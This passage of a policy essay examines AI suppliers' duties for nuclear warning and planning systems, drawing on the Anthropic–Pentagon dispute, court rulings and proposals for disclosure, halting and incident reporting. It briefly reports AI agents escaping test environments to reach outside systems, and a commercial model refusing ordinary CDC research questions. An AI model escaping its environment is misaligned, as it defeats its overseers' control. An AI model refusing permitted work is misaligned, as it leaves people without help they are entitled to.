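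A missile attack became the best-known example in the dispute, although the dispute was not about nuclear command. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei about using Claude to stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) instead describes an intercontinental missile, and cites a defence official who says Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had wanted a call "in real time" before it would allow an exception to one of its limits.

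Anthropic's account is different. In NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, a spokesperson said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Both accounts could be partly true, if Amodei offered the call for uses that the contract did not allow. Either way, Michael had a point, because a military cannot telephone a supplier while missiles are in flight. The two sides therefore have to settle every exception in advance.

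On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and Elon Musk's xAI also began supplying a model, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Although OpenAI got limits of its own, the Pentagon's ability to switch suppliers within hours suggests that one company's refusal will rarely prevent a military from using AI for a given purpose.

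Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August a district judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down its models once the military was using them.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department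 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

For now, the September ruling is a problem for any declaration that asks companies to keep control over their models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that Anthropic having trained the model and being able in theory to send updates was enough to uphold the designation. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. By the same reasoning, a developer that kept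 an off switch for safety reasons could be designated one.

### Six duties and who would enforce them

| Duty | What the company would do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No supply for launch functions | Refuse to provide a model that orders, sends or carries out a launch | The company, by refusing; the state, by banning such purchases |
| Disclosure of limits | List known failures, test results and uses it considers unsafe | The military buyer, by rejecting a model that comes without the list |
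| Testing access | Give government testers the complete system before anyone relies on it | The military buyer |
| Notice of changes | Announce any new model, filter or standing instruction in advance | The military buyer, by comparing software fingerprints |
| Incident reports | Report serious failures found anywhere, if they could affect the military version | A national regulator, through fines |
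| Ability to halt | Supply a tested way to switch the model off while the rest of the system keeps running | The military, which alone holds the switch |

**Testing** is the duty closest to current practice. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The company can still share what it learned while training the model. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A military should want that information even if it dislikes the supplier's limits.

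The disclosures should also cover cases where a model refuses to answer. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined to answer some questions from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this. A similar refusal would matter more in a warning centre, where staff may have only a few minutes to get an answer.

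**Notice of changes** is simple when the military holds its own copy of a model. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to alter it. Notice is harder with a cloud service. OpenAI can update its filters without changing the model, so an officer could get an answer in Monday's exercise and a refusal on Tuesday. The military should therefore use AI in nuclear warning or planning only if the model and its filters are frozen and it has tested them together.

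The best argument for **incident reports** is that AI agents left their test environments and reached outside systems during 2026. Such an escape shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, although Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, accepts that it does not prove a model could break into a nuclear command system. A military that uses a related model needs to hear about an escape within days. The military also has to report failures to the company, with the secrets removed, because a company that cannot see military prompts will not otherwise learn of them.

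**Only the military should be able to halt a system.** If the company also had an off switch, the government would have to worry that the company, or a hacker who broke into its systems, might turn off a warning tool during an attack. The company should make sure the military's switch works and explain what else stops when someone uses it.

Companies cannot sign a declaration between states, so the duties would have to reach them through the governments that buy their models:

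> We will not use a general-purpose AI model to order a nuclear launch, send the order or carry it out. We will not punish a company for refusing to supply one for that purpose. Our contracts for AI in nuclear warning or planning will require suppliers to disclose known failures, announce changes in advance and report incidents. No contract will require us to consult a supplier during a crisis, and only our own officers will be able to halt or replace a system in service.

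A government could still end its contract with a company that refused to let its AI perform launch functions, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. It could not ban that company from unrelated business, as Hegseth did. The United States would give up very little by accepting this protection, because it covers only launch functions, which the country has already promised to leave to people. Washington might still dislike any sentence that protects a refusal after this year's dispute.

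The clause limits what states use as well as what companies sell, because states can obtain many models without a contract. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and the developer then cannot refuse access, give notice or ask for reports. Some militaries will also train their own models. Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse their government, since Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In all these cases the state would have to do the testing and keep the incident records itself.

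### What earlier pledges produced

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, stating which risks they considered intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. Most published something by the deadline or soon after, though a few did not. Outsiders can compare these documents, but each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite them later, and nobody could impose a penalty. The frameworks mostly dealt with criminals, terrorists and models that escape control, and few covered military customers in much detail.

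The White House accord is too recent to judge by results. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If they do, the accord will have produced regular outside checks on the companies, which the Seoul pledge did not require.

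Each company could adopt a one-sentence policy against supplying models for nuclear launch functions, which would give an auditor a specific commitment to check. The auditor could then examine contracts, test reports and notices of changes. Kimball also wants independent audits of how militaries use AI in nuclear operations. The company's auditor could not carry these out, because the company often cannot see how the military uses its model.

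UNIDIR is preparing a voluntary code for companies that make military AI. It launched the project with the UN human rights office in February 2026, at the military AI summit in Spain, after a private meeting with industry representatives. UNIDIR (2026) names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as collaborators. According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, some other collaborators have asked not to be listed, and taking part does not imply endorsement or a binding commitment.

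So far the code has a process but no rules. Its planned scope is useful because it runs from design and testing to maintenance after delivery, where notices of changes and incident reports belong. UNIDIR also wants the code to show governments how to buy responsibly. A short nuclear annex with the six duties would give defence ministries contract language they could copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are not among the named collaborators, and the annex would matter much less without them because they supply the most capable models.

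### Who should answer for a failure

In the Rome Declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly proposed making developers liable. The argument for this is that developers know more about their systems than buyers do. A developer chooses the training data, sees the failed tests and decides what to tell the buyer, who receives a system whose reasoning nobody can fully trace. If a company faces no penalty for hiding a flaw, it has a reason to do so when competing for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

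Liability is a poor remedy for nuclear war, though, because no company could pay for the damage and few courts might be left to hear the case. Secrecy would also block most lawsuits over smaller failures.

American law on military equipment offers a more practical approach. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from lawsuits over designs that the government had approved, but only if they had warned the government of any dangers known to them but not to it. Under the same rule, an AI developer would be protected if the military used a model despite a weakness the developer had disclosed, but not if the developer had concealed it.

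Oliver Meier argues in the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026) that governments and legislators must impose rules on AI companies. Meier is responding to a speech that the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave at the Vatican in May. Olah said that money, geopolitics and pride sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside the companies must insist on it. Meier takes this as an admission that companies will not restrain themselves. Kimball largely agrees, saying that the industry's leaders have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on".

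Meier's conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, because a seven-minute speech that left out war shows little about how a company will behave. As Meier acknowledges, Anthropic accepted a serious loss of business to keep two limits. The government was trying to remove those limits, which is a bigger problem for Meier's argument. A government that buys AI for its nuclear command would also be the supplier's regulator, and it may want fewer restrictions than the company does.

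Others place the duty on states. Gryazin gives them primary responsibility in nuclear operations because they control the weapons, and asks developers for transparency, access for testing and systems that people can monitor and halt. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration, makes a more combative version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

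This argument is right about nuclear use, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that cannot see how a military uses its model cannot supervise a launch procedure. But suppliers still have obligations. Officials can be accountable for a decision only if they know how reliable their tools are, and the developer often has the best information about that. The state should therefore be accountable for how it uses AI in nuclear command, and the company for giving the state accurate and complete information.

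The government would still be checking its own purchases. A legislature could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring a classified report from the defence ministry each year. In it, the ministry would certify that its nuclear AI contracts contain the six duties, and list every failure that a supplier disclosed and the military accepted. In the United States, the committees that already receive reports on nuclear forces could do this without waiting for a declaration. Russia and China have no legislature independent enough to do the same, so other states would have to rely on what those governments chose to report.
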